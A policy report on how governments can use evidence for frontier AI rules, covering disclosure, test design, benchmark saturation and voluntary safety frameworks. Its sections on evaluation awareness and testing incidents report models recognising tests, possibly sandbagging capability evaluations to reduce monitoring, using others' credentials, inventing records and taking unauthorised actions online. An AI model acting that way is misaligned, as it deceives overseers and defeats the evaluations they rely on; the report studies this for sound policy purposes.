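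These ties give researchers a motive to play down risks, but they don't show how often researchers have done so. Other researchers, who chose the subject because AI worries them, may overstate the risks, and a developer may exaggerate a model's dangerous abilities to make it seem impressive. So bias is a good reason to distrust the evidence, but not to assume that the risks are larger than they look. This objection doesn't undermine Casper and colleagues' conclusion, because they want governments to collect better evidence instead of assuming the worst.

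#### Why waiting doesn't help

A government that waits for the missing evidence may never get it. Casper and colleagues think that developers have a reason not to create it. They quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who report possible dangers by email, because an opposing lawyer could later use the emails in court. An engineer who follows this advice will leave no record for researchers to find.

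Casper and colleagues add that industries have often demanded more evidence as a way to delay regulation. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They print his words beside recent criticism of SB 1047 and challenge readers to tell the two apart. The similarity shows that a reasonable-sounding request can serve a bad purpose, but not that the critics of SB 1047 had one, since people who sincerely want better evidence would use much the same words.

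Casper and colleagues also accuse the 2024 group of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of the 17 academics had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta and Databricks, and the original article didn't mention those ties. A later version said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but didn't name the companies. Readers should have had that information, but it doesn't affect the strength of the argument about harmful mistakes.

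#### Process and substantive rules

The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between *substantive regulation*, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, and *process regulation*, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition labels is process regulation.

Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules help to improve understanding.

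"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 objectives that governments could pursue without deciding which AI risks are real. A developer training a new frontier model would register it, report its own assessment of the risks and let an independent assessor write another. It would also document its security and any procedure for shutting the model down, and report serious incidents after release. The law would protect employees who reported violations.

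One of Casper and colleagues' objectives is to let courts compare a developer's documents with those of its peers, so that developers compete to be careful. But a developer that feared being sued would then have a strong reason to copy its rivals' practices, even if nobody had shown that they worked. Common practice could become a legal standard without any new evidence.

#### What seven jurisdictions had done

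Casper and colleagues compared their list of 15 objectives with the rules of seven jurisdictions in February 2025. The EU had fully adopted nine objectives and partly adopted five. China and South Korea had each fully adopted three. The UK, the United States and Canada had each set up a government institute, which is one of the objectives, but had none of the other 14 in force. Brazil had only proposals. None of the seven had adopted the objective of comparing documents in court.

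The comparison is out of date because California has since passed a disclosure law. It also counts rules rather than the information they produce. A country with a strict duty to report incidents may still receive no reports if developers interpret "incident" narrowly.

#### The objections they answer

One objection is that 15 requirements would burden developers. Casper and colleagues reply that paperwork is much less of a burden than a ban, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to meet some of the most demanding requirements, such as assessing risks. This reply is good for the largest developers but weaker for a small one that made no such promises and has no staff to write the reports.

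Critics also worry that disclosure will lead to stricter rules. The researchers accept that this happens, but point out that people would first have to read the information and decide that it justified them. They think it would be strange to protect a democratic society from information about the products it uses. A developer could still reasonably fear that politicians would overreact to one alarming report, which is a reason to publish test results with enough detail for outsiders to interpret them.

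### Where the two sides agree

The dispute is milder than the papers' titles suggest, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussing their paper. Both sides want developers to disclose more, and both accept that a lack of evidence can justify delaying the most restrictive rules.

They have also moved closer since 2024. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) is an interview with Bommasani about a later paper, which 20 scholars published in *Science*. Bommasani says policy can speed up the production of evidence, so that governments aren't "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He also acknowledges that people have used the desire for evidence to obstruct regulation, one of Casper's main complaints.

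The California report supports several items on Casper's list, including whistleblower protection, outside testing and incident reporting. It describes thresholds based on computing power or similar measures as imperfect but often necessary, whereas the 2024 article mainly criticised the lack of evidence for them.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. The 2024 group wanted researchers to work out how much disclosure was worthwhile, while Casper and colleagues would require disclosure now and adjust it later. Who is right depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be.

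### A decision with invented numbers

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much evidence a government needs in different circumstances. Suppose a government is deciding whether to require a safety practice that costs 10, in any unit of money. If the risk is real, the loss will be 400, and the practice will halve it. If the risk isn't real, the practice achieves nothing.

The practice saves 200 if the risk is real, so its expected saving is 200 × *p*, where *p* is the chance that the risk is real. This exceeds the cost of 10 when *p* is more than 5%. An official who thought the risk had only a 10% chance of being real would therefore still have good reason to act.

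The official may also doubt the practice. If there is an even chance that it does nothing, the expected saving falls to 100 × *p*, and *p* has to exceed 10%. In general, acting pays when

*p* > cost ÷ (chance that the practice works × loss it prevents if it works)

Strong evidence that a practice works can therefore make up for weak evidence about the risk. A trial that proved the practice worked would lower the threshold for recommending it from 10% to 5%, even without new evidence about the risk. Public arguments about AI rules are mostly about whether the dangers are real, but a government could sometimes decide more easily by testing the practice.

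The government needs stronger evidence when it counts only the losses that AI adds. If people could cause 300 of the 400 in losses without AI, the model adds only 100 and the practice prevents 50. The government should then act only if the chance is above 20%.

A rule that is hard to undo also needs more evidence. Suppose the government can't repeal the rule after it stops being useful, so the total cost rises to 40 with no extra benefit. The bar is again 20%. If the rule expired unless legislators renewed it, the cost might stay close to 10.

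| Situation | Chance of a real risk above which acting pays |
|---|---|
| The practice costs 10 and prevents a loss of 200 | 5% |
| There is an even chance that the practice does nothing | 10% |
| AI adds only 100 of the 400 in losses | 20% |
| The rule is hard to repeal and costs 40 in total | 20% |
| A reporting rule costs 1 and reveals in time whether the risk is real | about 0.5% |

Each row after the first changes one thing about the basic case. The last row needs more explanation because a reporting rule does not prevent harm by itself.

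#### When acting produces evidence

If the chance that the risk is real is 4%, the practice isn't worth its cost of 10, because the expected saving is only 8. But the government could first spend 1 on a rule that makes developers report incidents. If the reports show that the risk is real, the government can then require the practice and save 190, which is the 200 prevented minus the cost of 10. The expected gain from the reporting rule is 4% of 190, minus 1, or 6.6. The rule is worth having as long as the chance that the risk is real is above about 0.5%.

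Requiring reports first can be better even when requiring the practice immediately would be worthwhile. If the risk has a 20% chance of being real, requiring the practice immediately gains 30 on average. Requiring reports first gains 37, because the government avoids spending 10 when the risk isn't real.

That result depends on the reports arriving in time to prevent the loss. If there is an even chance that they arrive too late, the gain from starting with them falls from 37 to 18, and the government should require the practice immediately. So the case for learning first is strong when harms develop slowly and weak when they could be sudden.

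#### When nobody knows the probability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists whom Casper and colleagues quote, argue that estimates of the probability of a disaster from AGI aren't meaningful because there is no past data to check them against.

They are right that an official who wrote "7%" would be guessing. But the official still has to decide, and can use the calculation by judging only whether the chance is clearly above or below the bar. If the bar is 5%, an official who rejects the practice should be able to explain why the risk is less likely than that. If reasonable guesses fall on both sides of the bar, gathering more evidence becomes more attractive, provided it is inexpensive.

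### Matching the evidence to the measure

The calculation supports a rough scale, on which a government needs more evidence for measures that cost more and are harder to reverse.

Recommendations for disclosure and incident reporting need the least evidence. The government should have a plausible account of how the harm could happen and a decision that the information might change. It doesn't need proof that the harm has occurred, since the reports are how it would find out.

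Mandatory safeguards need more evidence than voluntary ones because they affect what users can do. Before requiring filters for dangerous chemistry questions, a government should have evidence that models help attackers more than existing tools do. It should also know roughly how many attacks the filters stop and how many legitimate questions they block. A filter that works in a laboratory could still do more harm than good if it stops thousands of students from getting help.

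Bans and long pauses need the most evidence, partly because they could make things worse if less careful rivals carry on. Suppose a ban is as likely to increase the loss of 400 by half as to cut it by half. The expected saving is then zero, so even certainty that the risk is real wouldn't justify the ban. The government would also need evidence about how rivals would respond.

The name of a measure only roughly indicates how much evidence it needs. OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training in summer 2026 was short and easy to reverse, so it needed much less evidence than a national ban on training would. A disclosure rule that sounds simple could need more evidence if it forced a developer to redesign its products to collect the information.

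#### If disclosure is expensive

Developers have to pay people to write reports, and officials have to read them. Reports can also help attackers by revealing how a model's security works. Casper and colleagues partly address this risk by asking only for general information about security, and by letting developers remove sensitive details from the public versions while governments see the full reports. Governments then have to protect their copies from theft.

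These costs can change the answer. If the reporting rule in the example cost 8 instead of 1, it would be worth having only if the chance of a real risk were above about 4%. That is close to the 5% chance at which the government could require the practice itself, so the reports would have little advantage.

A cheap reporting rule can also fail if the reports contain nothing useful. Developers might describe their safety culture at length and leave out the tests that went badly. If the rule had a cost of 1 but there were only a one-in-five chance that the reports would reveal a real danger, the bar would rise from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

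Despite this objection, the low bar for disclosure is still justified for some disclosures. A government can start with a few items that would affect a later decision, such as serious incidents and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and add others if officials find they need them. By trying this, the government would learn how much disclosure is useful, which would partly satisfy the 2024 group that wanted to know.

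#### If there is no time to learn

A sudden catastrophe is a harder case, because there may be no smaller incidents to report first. Tests might not give a warning either. The California report cites evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, which could lead testers to underestimate how dangerous the models will be after release. In the example, a reporting rule has no value if it can't give a warning in time, even if it costs very little.

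A government then has to rely on prediction. Bommasani and colleagues argue in the California report that this is a normal use of evidence, since nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know it would cause enormous harm. The comparison supports giving some weight to theory and simulations about AI, but much less than to predictions about a bomb, because scientists understand nuclear explosions far better than they understand how an AI system might escape human control.

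A government can also give large loss estimates too much weight. If the loss in the example were 40,000 instead of 400, the government should act even if the chance were only 0.05%, so anyone could justify almost any rule by imagining a bigger disaster. A government can guard against this by asking for a step-by-step account of how the disaster would happen and testing the steps it can. For a biological attack, researchers could check whether a model helps a novice obtain materials or correct a failed experiment, without waiting for anyone to make a weapon.

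In February 2025, Anthropic reported a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. In May, it added these safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that they were needed, although it hadn't proved that the model was dangerous. That standard was reasonable for safeguards that a developer could later relax, but it would be a poor one for a permanent ban, because developers can almost never rule out every danger.

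For more drastic measures, governments can at least avoid losing time after a warning by planning their response in advance. The 2024 group proposed a "blueprint" that would match possible developments, such as a model gaining a particular dangerous ability, to policy responses. People who disagree about whether a model will ever be able to help a novice make a virus could still agree on what to do if one can. A government could write the emergency rule, decide which test results would bring it into force and arrange who would run the tests.

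But this works only if the warning comes before the harm. Where the warning might come too late, the government has to choose safeguards using the evidence it already has, and it makes sense to start with those that cost little and are easy to remove.

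## Wording recommendations that stay useful

A government that has enough evidence to act still has to write down what it wants developers to do. If the advice is vague, developers can claim to follow it whatever they do, but if it names a particular test, new models may make that test outdated within months.

### From a finding to a recommendation

To turn a research finding into a recommendation, an agency has to answer five questions:

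1. What did the researchers find?
2. Does the finding hold for other models and settings?
3. What action would help?
4. Who should take it?
5. Is it worth the cost?

Research can answer the questions about what happened and where else it would happen. It also helps with the other questions, but to answer those the agency has to decide which harms matter most and who should pay to prevent them.

AISI's Zero Energy test, the simulated attack on a company's network, is a useful example because a British agency has already based advice on it.

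The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the test in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra had 12 runs. A model that succeeds only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of solving the test in all 12, so the result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra usually succeeds, but not that it always will.

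AISI has not yet reported results for other developers' models. It tested the models without the safeguards that the public versions have. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than of whether it can get in.

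Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Another agency could have responded to the same test result by telling developers to restrict who can use such models. That would make attacks harder, but it would also keep the models from security staff who want to find flaws before criminals do. To choose which action to recommend, an agency has to judge whether easier attacks or security staff losing access would do more harm.

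The British advice gives the work to every organisation with old computers, while a recommendation to developers would give it to a handful of companies. An agency might choose the developers because they created the danger, which is a view about fairness. It might choose the organisations because attackers will soon have other models anyway, which is a prediction that could be wrong.

The median successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 12 runs cost roughly $2,000. Building the simulation and delaying a release are the expensive parts. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* proposed starting with automated tests that take one to two weeks, including reporting, and running tests that last several weeks only if the earlier results were worrying.

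An agency that had answered these five questions might recommend that developers test any model likely to match GPT-6 Astra at hacking on a simulated network, and share the results with the government. It could also publish its answers. If AISI later found that models from other developers couldn't solve Zero Energy, officials would know which recommendations depended on the earlier result.

### Four levels of detail

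Almost everyone who writes about frontier AI safety recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before release. An agency could write this advice in at least four ways:

| Level of detail | Wording | How an outsider could check it | How it would have fared by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General aim | Know what harm a model could do before it can do any | Hardly at all | Still sound |
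| Practice | Test models for dangerous capabilities before release | Ask whether the developer ran tests | Mostly sound, but some harm now comes before release |
| Method | Before release, find out whether the model can take over a simulated company network that no earlier model has beaten | Inspect the test records | Sound, as long as testers can keep building harder networks |
| Named test with a pass mark | Release a model only if it solves Zero Energy in fewer than one run in ten | Compare two numbers | Both Astra models would have failed |

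The recommendation that names a test is the easiest to check but would have gone out of date first. Engadget reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI had also replaced an easier simulation, The Last Ones, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April became the first model to complete it.

A pass mark on Zero Energy would have been useful once, because it would have flagged the Astra models. But every later model with similar skills would also fail, and the test couldn't show which was the most dangerous. The government would then have to block all of them or write a new rule.

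#### Two benchmarks that aged quickly

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems that people use to compare models. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected set of 43 problems, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier *saturated*, meaning that the best scores were too close to the maximum to tell models apart.

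The two scores aren't exactly comparable because Epoch changed the problems, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise. A rule written in July 2025 to "give extra scrutiny to any model that scores above 50%" would have applied to no models at first and to every leading model 14 months later.

OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, in February 2026 after finding that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also audited 138 problems that models often got wrong. At least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a model that solved every problem correctly could have scored as low as 84% and missed a pass mark of 90%.

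OpenAI recommended a different benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew that recommendation in July. An agency that followed OpenAI's advice both times would have had to revise its guidance twice in about five months.

#### What carries over to safety tests

FrontierMath and SWE-bench measure skill at mathematics and programming, not safety. But any fixed test of ability can saturate or contain mistakes, including a test of dangerous ability, as Zero Energy shows.

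Mistakes in a safety test have different consequences from mistakes in a product comparison. A customer choosing a programming tool is worse off if a score is too high, for example because the model had already seen the answers. When a test measures knowledge of weapons, a score that is too low is worse, because faulty marking could keep a dangerous model under the threshold for extra safeguards.

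Models may not improve this quickly at every dangerous skill. Developers train them heavily on mathematics and programming because customers want those skills and a computer can check the answers. Hacking draws on many of the same skills, so models may improve at it just as quickly, but growing a virus in a laboratory also takes physical work that a model can't practise on a computer.

Some safety tests measure how a model behaves rather than how capable it is. A developer wants its model to score 100% on a test of whether it obeys warnings, so a perfect score doesn't mean the test needs replacing, unless the model behaves well only because it has recognised the test.

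### When models recognise the test

A better benchmark can replace a saturated one. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested, is a deeper problem because it weakens testing itself. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release and safeguard decisions to evaluations.

Models are getting better at recognising tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models can look artificial to the next. Newer models more easily notice made-up data or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to recognising them nearly as often as American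 models do.

A pass on a safety test is weaker evidence if models can recognise the test and behave well during it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one new model in five would ignore safety warnings in real use. A test catches 90% of these bad models and wrongly fails 5% of the good ones. When a model passes, the chance that it is bad falls from 20% to about 3%. Now suppose bad models recognise the test half the time and behave well whenever they do. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 13%. If they always recognise it, a pass is no evidence that the model is safe.

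#### A study with a surprising result

Models don't always behave better when they recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real use. The test measured whether an agent respects warnings it meets during a long task. The real-use cases were comparable situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

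All six models did 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points worse in the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). In 57% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, they wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases in real use.

Much of the difference seems to come from how the models interpreted the test's purpose. They succeeded in 46.1% of all attempts, and in 61.3% of those where they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings. They succeeded in only 22.8% of attempts where they interpreted it as a test of resisting *prompt injection* (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). A model that interprets the test this way may well treat a genuine warning as part of the attack.

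To check whether these guesses caused the behaviour, Hsu and Arnesen told models about the evaluation. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose moved their scores substantially in one direction, and telling them a wrong purpose moved their scores substantially in the other. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, where the researchers could match the situations only approximately. The researchers also counted only what models wrote down, so they would have missed a model that recognised a test without mentioning it.

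It is reassuring that those models were more careful with real users than the test suggested. But the result also raises a concern about testing, because if a model's guess about the purpose of a test can lower its score by this much, a different guess could raise it.

Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Anthropic also thinks a model could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to improve its chances of release or to reduce monitoring. More realistic tests help, but Anthropic doesn't consider them enough.

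#### What a recommendation can still ask for

The advice to test models still holds, but passing a test is a poor reason to relax other protections. An agency could ask developers to report how often a model wrote that it was being tested, and how its behaviour in tests compared with its behaviour in use. OpenAI has started to track that difference.

OpenAI still uses fixed tests to compare models and notice when a new one has got worse. This is reasonable when both versions recognise the test about equally often. It is riskier across generations, because a newer model might score higher only by being better at guessing what the testers want.

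OpenAI also uses auditing agents, which are AI systems given a lot of computing power to search for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records without telling the user. An auditor that varies its approach is harder to prepare for than a fixed set of questions, though a model could learn to recognise auditors too.

A recommendation to rely less on tests and monitor models more closely in use could age just as badly, because monitoring is also getting harder. AISI's researchers have been tracking the conditions that make it possible to catch an agent doing something undesirable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of these conditions are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

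### When testing itself causes harm

Incidents reported in 2026 showed that testing AI agents can itself be dangerous. Writers of early guidance had mostly treated testing only as a way to discover dangers. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. In August, Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents using models from Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

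Testing a model for dangerous abilities often means switching off its safeguards and prompting it to act as harmfully as it can. Developers and governments therefore need safety rules for the tests themselves. Testers should limit what the agent can reach, watch it while it works, and decide beforehand who can stop the test and who will tell anyone affected. The incident practices that NIST and its partners issued in October cover some of this. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes keeping models in isolated computer environments during research.

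AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, so a set-up error that gave the models too much access affected only a simulated company. People writing recommendations should assume that testers will sometimes make such mistakes.

The incidents also show a weakness in the phrase "before release". Developers could follow the advice exactly and still let an untested agent work on their own systems for months. In October, the AI Security Institute noted that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. Better wording would be "before the model can reach outside systems, and again before release".

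Making a test safer can make it less realistic. Cutting it off from the internet protects outsiders, but the missing connection is also a clue to the model that the situation isn't real. An agency shouldn't tell developers to make tests as realistic as possible without saying how much risk to other people is acceptable.

### Remedies and what they cost

Agencies can't predict which test will fail next, but they can write advice that is easier to correct.

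#### Leave the method open

An agency can state a goal, such as finding out whether a model could take over a company's network, and let developers choose how to meet it. This wording remains valid when new tests replace old ones. However, a developer can choose an easy test and then announce that its model is safe.

One protection is to make developers state in advance which result would count as dangerous, as the AI Security Institute aimed to do for its own evaluations.

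The EU code uses another kind of open wording when it asks for "state-of-the-art" evaluations, a term that doesn't need rewriting as methods improve. But someone has to decide which methods qualify as state of the art, and the companies being judged know the most about them.

#### Put the details in an annex

An agency can keep its main advice short and put tests, numbers and examples in an annex that it can revise separately. NIST's second draft on misuse similarly puts its testing advice in appendices.

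Putting details in an annex is risky because they often determine how strict the advice is. If an official changes "ten outside testers for two weeks" to "two outside testers for three days" in an annex, the main recommendation to use outside testers stays the same, and few people may notice the change. The agency should therefore announce changes to the annex and invite comments on the important ones, although this gives up some of the speed that made the annex attractive.

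#### Set review dates and triggers

A fixed review date forces an agency to revisit its advice even if nobody complains. If advice is equally likely to go out of date at any point between reviews, it stays uncorrected for half a cycle on average, which is 30 months under ISO's five-year cycle and six months under an annual one. By comparison, the FrontierMath Tier 4 benchmark went from very hard to saturated in 14 months.

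Frequent reviews take up the time of agency staff and of everyone who comments. A large developer can pay someone to respond every year, but a small charity may give up after the second round, which would leave the agency hearing mostly from companies.

An agency can avoid some unnecessary reviews by also naming events that trigger an early one. These might include a model solving a recommended test in more than half its runs, or a test affecting somebody else's computers. The agency has to think of these events beforehand, and someone has to watch for them. An official who listed only test scores in 2025 would have had no trigger for the attack on Hugging Face. A broader trigger, such as "any serious incident", would have covered it, but people could argue more about what counts as serious.

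#### Retire advice openly

When advice stops being useful, an agency can leave the old text online, marked with the date and reason it was withdrawn. OpenAI did roughly this when it stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and published its audit. Others who used the benchmark could read the reasons and decide whether to stop too.

By contrast, NIST dropped the option of cancelling a release from its second draft on misuse without publishing a reason.

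Openly retiring a test can embarrass an agency, because opponents may accuse it of having been wrong or of giving in to industry. It can also leave a gap if there is no better test yet, but an acknowledged gap is safer than a test that gives false reassurance.

### Living guidelines in medicine

Medical guideline developers have experience with most of these remedies. In a *living guideline*, a panel keeps searching for new research and revises individual recommendations when the evidence changes, instead of rewriting the whole document every few years.

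The World Health Organization (WHO) used this method for COVID-19 drugs. In September 2020 it recommended steroids for severely ill patients. Two months later it advised against the antiviral remdesivir for patients in hospital. In April 2022, after new trial results, it suggested remdesivir for people with milder illness who were at high risk of needing hospital care. Doctors could see what had changed and which patients the new advice covered, and the advice on steroids stayed in place.

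The WHO panel rated how certain the evidence was separately from how strongly it recommended a drug. The steroid recommendation was "strong", while those on remdesivir were "conditional". Similar labels would help AI developers plan. A company could build a permanent procedure around strong advice and respond to conditional advice with inexpensive measures that are easy to change.

Living guidelines are expensive because they need a permanent staff to find and assess studies. Frequent changes also burden readers, who have to retrain people and rewrite procedures. A panel should therefore change a recommendation only if new evidence would lead someone to act differently.

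The method would be harder to use for AI. Remdesivir was the same drug in 2022 as in 2020, so new trials added to the old ones. A study of a safeguard on last year's model may not apply to this year's, so a panel would have to check again whether each old finding still held. WHO could also use large randomised trials run by independent researchers, whereas much of the evidence about frontier models comes from their developers. Unlike a drug, a model may also detect that it is being tested, so its test results may not show how it behaves in ordinary use.

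Parts of the method would still transfer. The International AI Safety Report's interim updates already revise findings between full editions, though not recommendations. An agency could start by continually updating a few items that go out of date quickly, such as tests for hacking, and revise its advice on board oversight less often.

### How often agencies have revised their documents

| Document | First version | Later versions | Position in early December 2026 |
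|---|---|---|---|
| UK list of emerging practices | 27 October 2023 | No second edition appears to exist; AISI published a narrower paper on safety frameworks in February 2025 | More than three years old; AISI began work on new technical best practice in October 2026 |
| NIST's drafts on misuse, AI 800-1 | July 2024 | Second draft on 15 January 2025 | No final version appears to exist |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | First draft in November 2024 | Drafts in December 2024 and March 2025; final text on 10 July 2025 | No revised edition appears to have followed |

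NIST and the EU chairs revised their texts quickly while they were writing them. Revision seems to have slowed or stopped once the deadline passed or political support was gone. The UK called its list "emerging", which implied that a more settled version might follow, but there was no deadline for writing one.

A document can stay current without a new edition. Much of the UK list is general enough to remain useful, including its advice to decide on safeguards before a dangerous model exists. But the record suggests that agencies should be careful about publishing details that will need frequent correction, because they may not make those corrections.

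### Choosing between precision and generality

Precise advice lets outsiders check what a developer did. If an agency asks for ten runs on a particular simulation, a journalist can ask for the ten results. General advice, such as a request for "adequate testing", lasts longer partly because it is hard to break. A developer that spends an afternoon on testing can claim to have complied.

Agencies can combine a lasting aim with specific details. The UK prime minister's proposals of November 2026 are a possible start. According to 10 Downing Street, one of his four guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. That aim could last for decades, but it doesn't specify what the experts may see or what happens if they find a problem. AISI's planned international standards could supply those details.

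A single recommendation could have the same structure:

- *Goal:* Before a model can reach outside systems, and again before release, its developer should know whether the model could take over a company's network without human help.
- *Method, December 2026:* Run the model with its safeguards off on a simulated network that no earlier model has beaten. Keep the network off the internet. Report every result, and how often the model wrote that it was being tested.
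- *Next review:* June 2027, or sooner if a model solves the network in more than half its runs or a test affects an outside system.
- *Retired:* The Last Ones, because a model completed it in April 2026.

This only works if somebody carries out the review in June. An agency with a permanent testing team, such as AISI, could reasonably include the method and update it. An agency that can't promise updates would do better to publish the goal and have each developer publicly commit to its own test and danger level before seeing the results. Some developers would choose lenient levels, but outsiders could at least compare them, which they can't do when the only published standard is "adequate testing".

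## When voluntary practice becomes a duty

A developer that has publicly committed to a safety practice can change its mind, as Anthropic did about its promise to pause. Legislators can prevent this by making the practice a legal duty, but they may then require something that doesn't work or that developers are still learning to do.

Schuett and colleagues included a simple model of how practices become law in their 2023 survey paper:

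1. Companies experiment with different ways of governing AI.
2. Best practices emerge.
3. Those practices inform standards, such as those of ISO and NIST.
4. Legislators write the standards into law.

If events followed this order, developers would drop some poor practices and standards committees would reject others before anyone had to follow them. But Schuett and colleagues added that the steps often happen in parallel, as they did with safety frameworks.

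### How safety frameworks entered the law

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed in December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. A few days later, on 21 May, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. They promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025, and to set thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Four more companies joined later.

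On the same day as the Seoul announcement, EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Only three developers had published a framework by then, so legislators created these duties before most companies had explained how they would meet them.

| Step in the model | What happened with safety frameworks |
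|---|---|
| 1. Companies experiment | From September 2023, and developers still rewrite their frameworks |
| 2. Best practices emerge | Twelve companies had frameworks by December 2025, with large differences between them |
| 3. Practices inform standards | The EU code of July 2025 took the place of a technical standard |
| 4. Standards enter law | The EU approved its Act in May 2024, and its duties for these models began in August 2025; California's law took effect in January 2026 |

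No technical standard for frontier safety frameworks appears to have existed when the EU's duties took effect. The code of practice, published three weeks earlier, served in place of one.

California also acted without waiting for a standard. In September 2025, its governor signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish frameworks. In findings quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules, the legislature called publishing frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established. The legislature relied on common use rather than evidence that frameworks reduce harm, though a duty to disclose needs less evidence than a duty to adopt a costly safeguard.

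### How far developers follow voluntary lists

Some companies didn't even keep their promise to publish a safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* names six Seoul signatories that hadn't published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR's count of signatories implies that eight had not done so.

#### Scores against the UK list

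Soon after the UK published its 2023 list, a group of 15 researchers checked six developers' policies against it. In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues explain that a company received two points for each of the 42 practices it met, one for each it might meet and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people scored and checked each item.

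Anthropic came first with 82% of the available points, and Meta came last with 48%. A company that left the reviewers unsure about every practice would have scored 50%. None of the six companies invited outsiders to assess its training data, and none followed the practice of preparing to withdraw a model quickly if people misused it. All six did safety research, which made the reviewers suspect that the UK had worded that practice too vaguely.

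The review measured what companies had written. Anthropic, for example, lost points on training data partly because it apparently thought the government was asking only about users' data. The reviewers also called the list "best practice", a label the UK government had avoided.

#### Scores against the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines commitments that 16 companies made to the US government from July 2023 onwards. It splits eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checks each company against them, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024.

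The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no public evidence of action, so a company could score zero even if it had acted. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and companies have good reason to keep details of their security from thieves. Some of the 16 companies hardly develop models, so a promise to protect model weights made little sense for them. The researchers recommend that governments tailor commitments to each kind of company and specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them.

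#### Scores against other industries

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, from the organisation SaferAI, uses a stricter standard. It scores twelve frameworks from 0 to 100% on each of 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than tentative ones ("we may consider").

Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every framework scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would accept. Eight of the twelve scored zero on having a senior executive in charge of risk.

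| Developer | Score against the UK list, 2023 | Score for its safety framework, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 18% |
| OpenAI | 74% | 33% |
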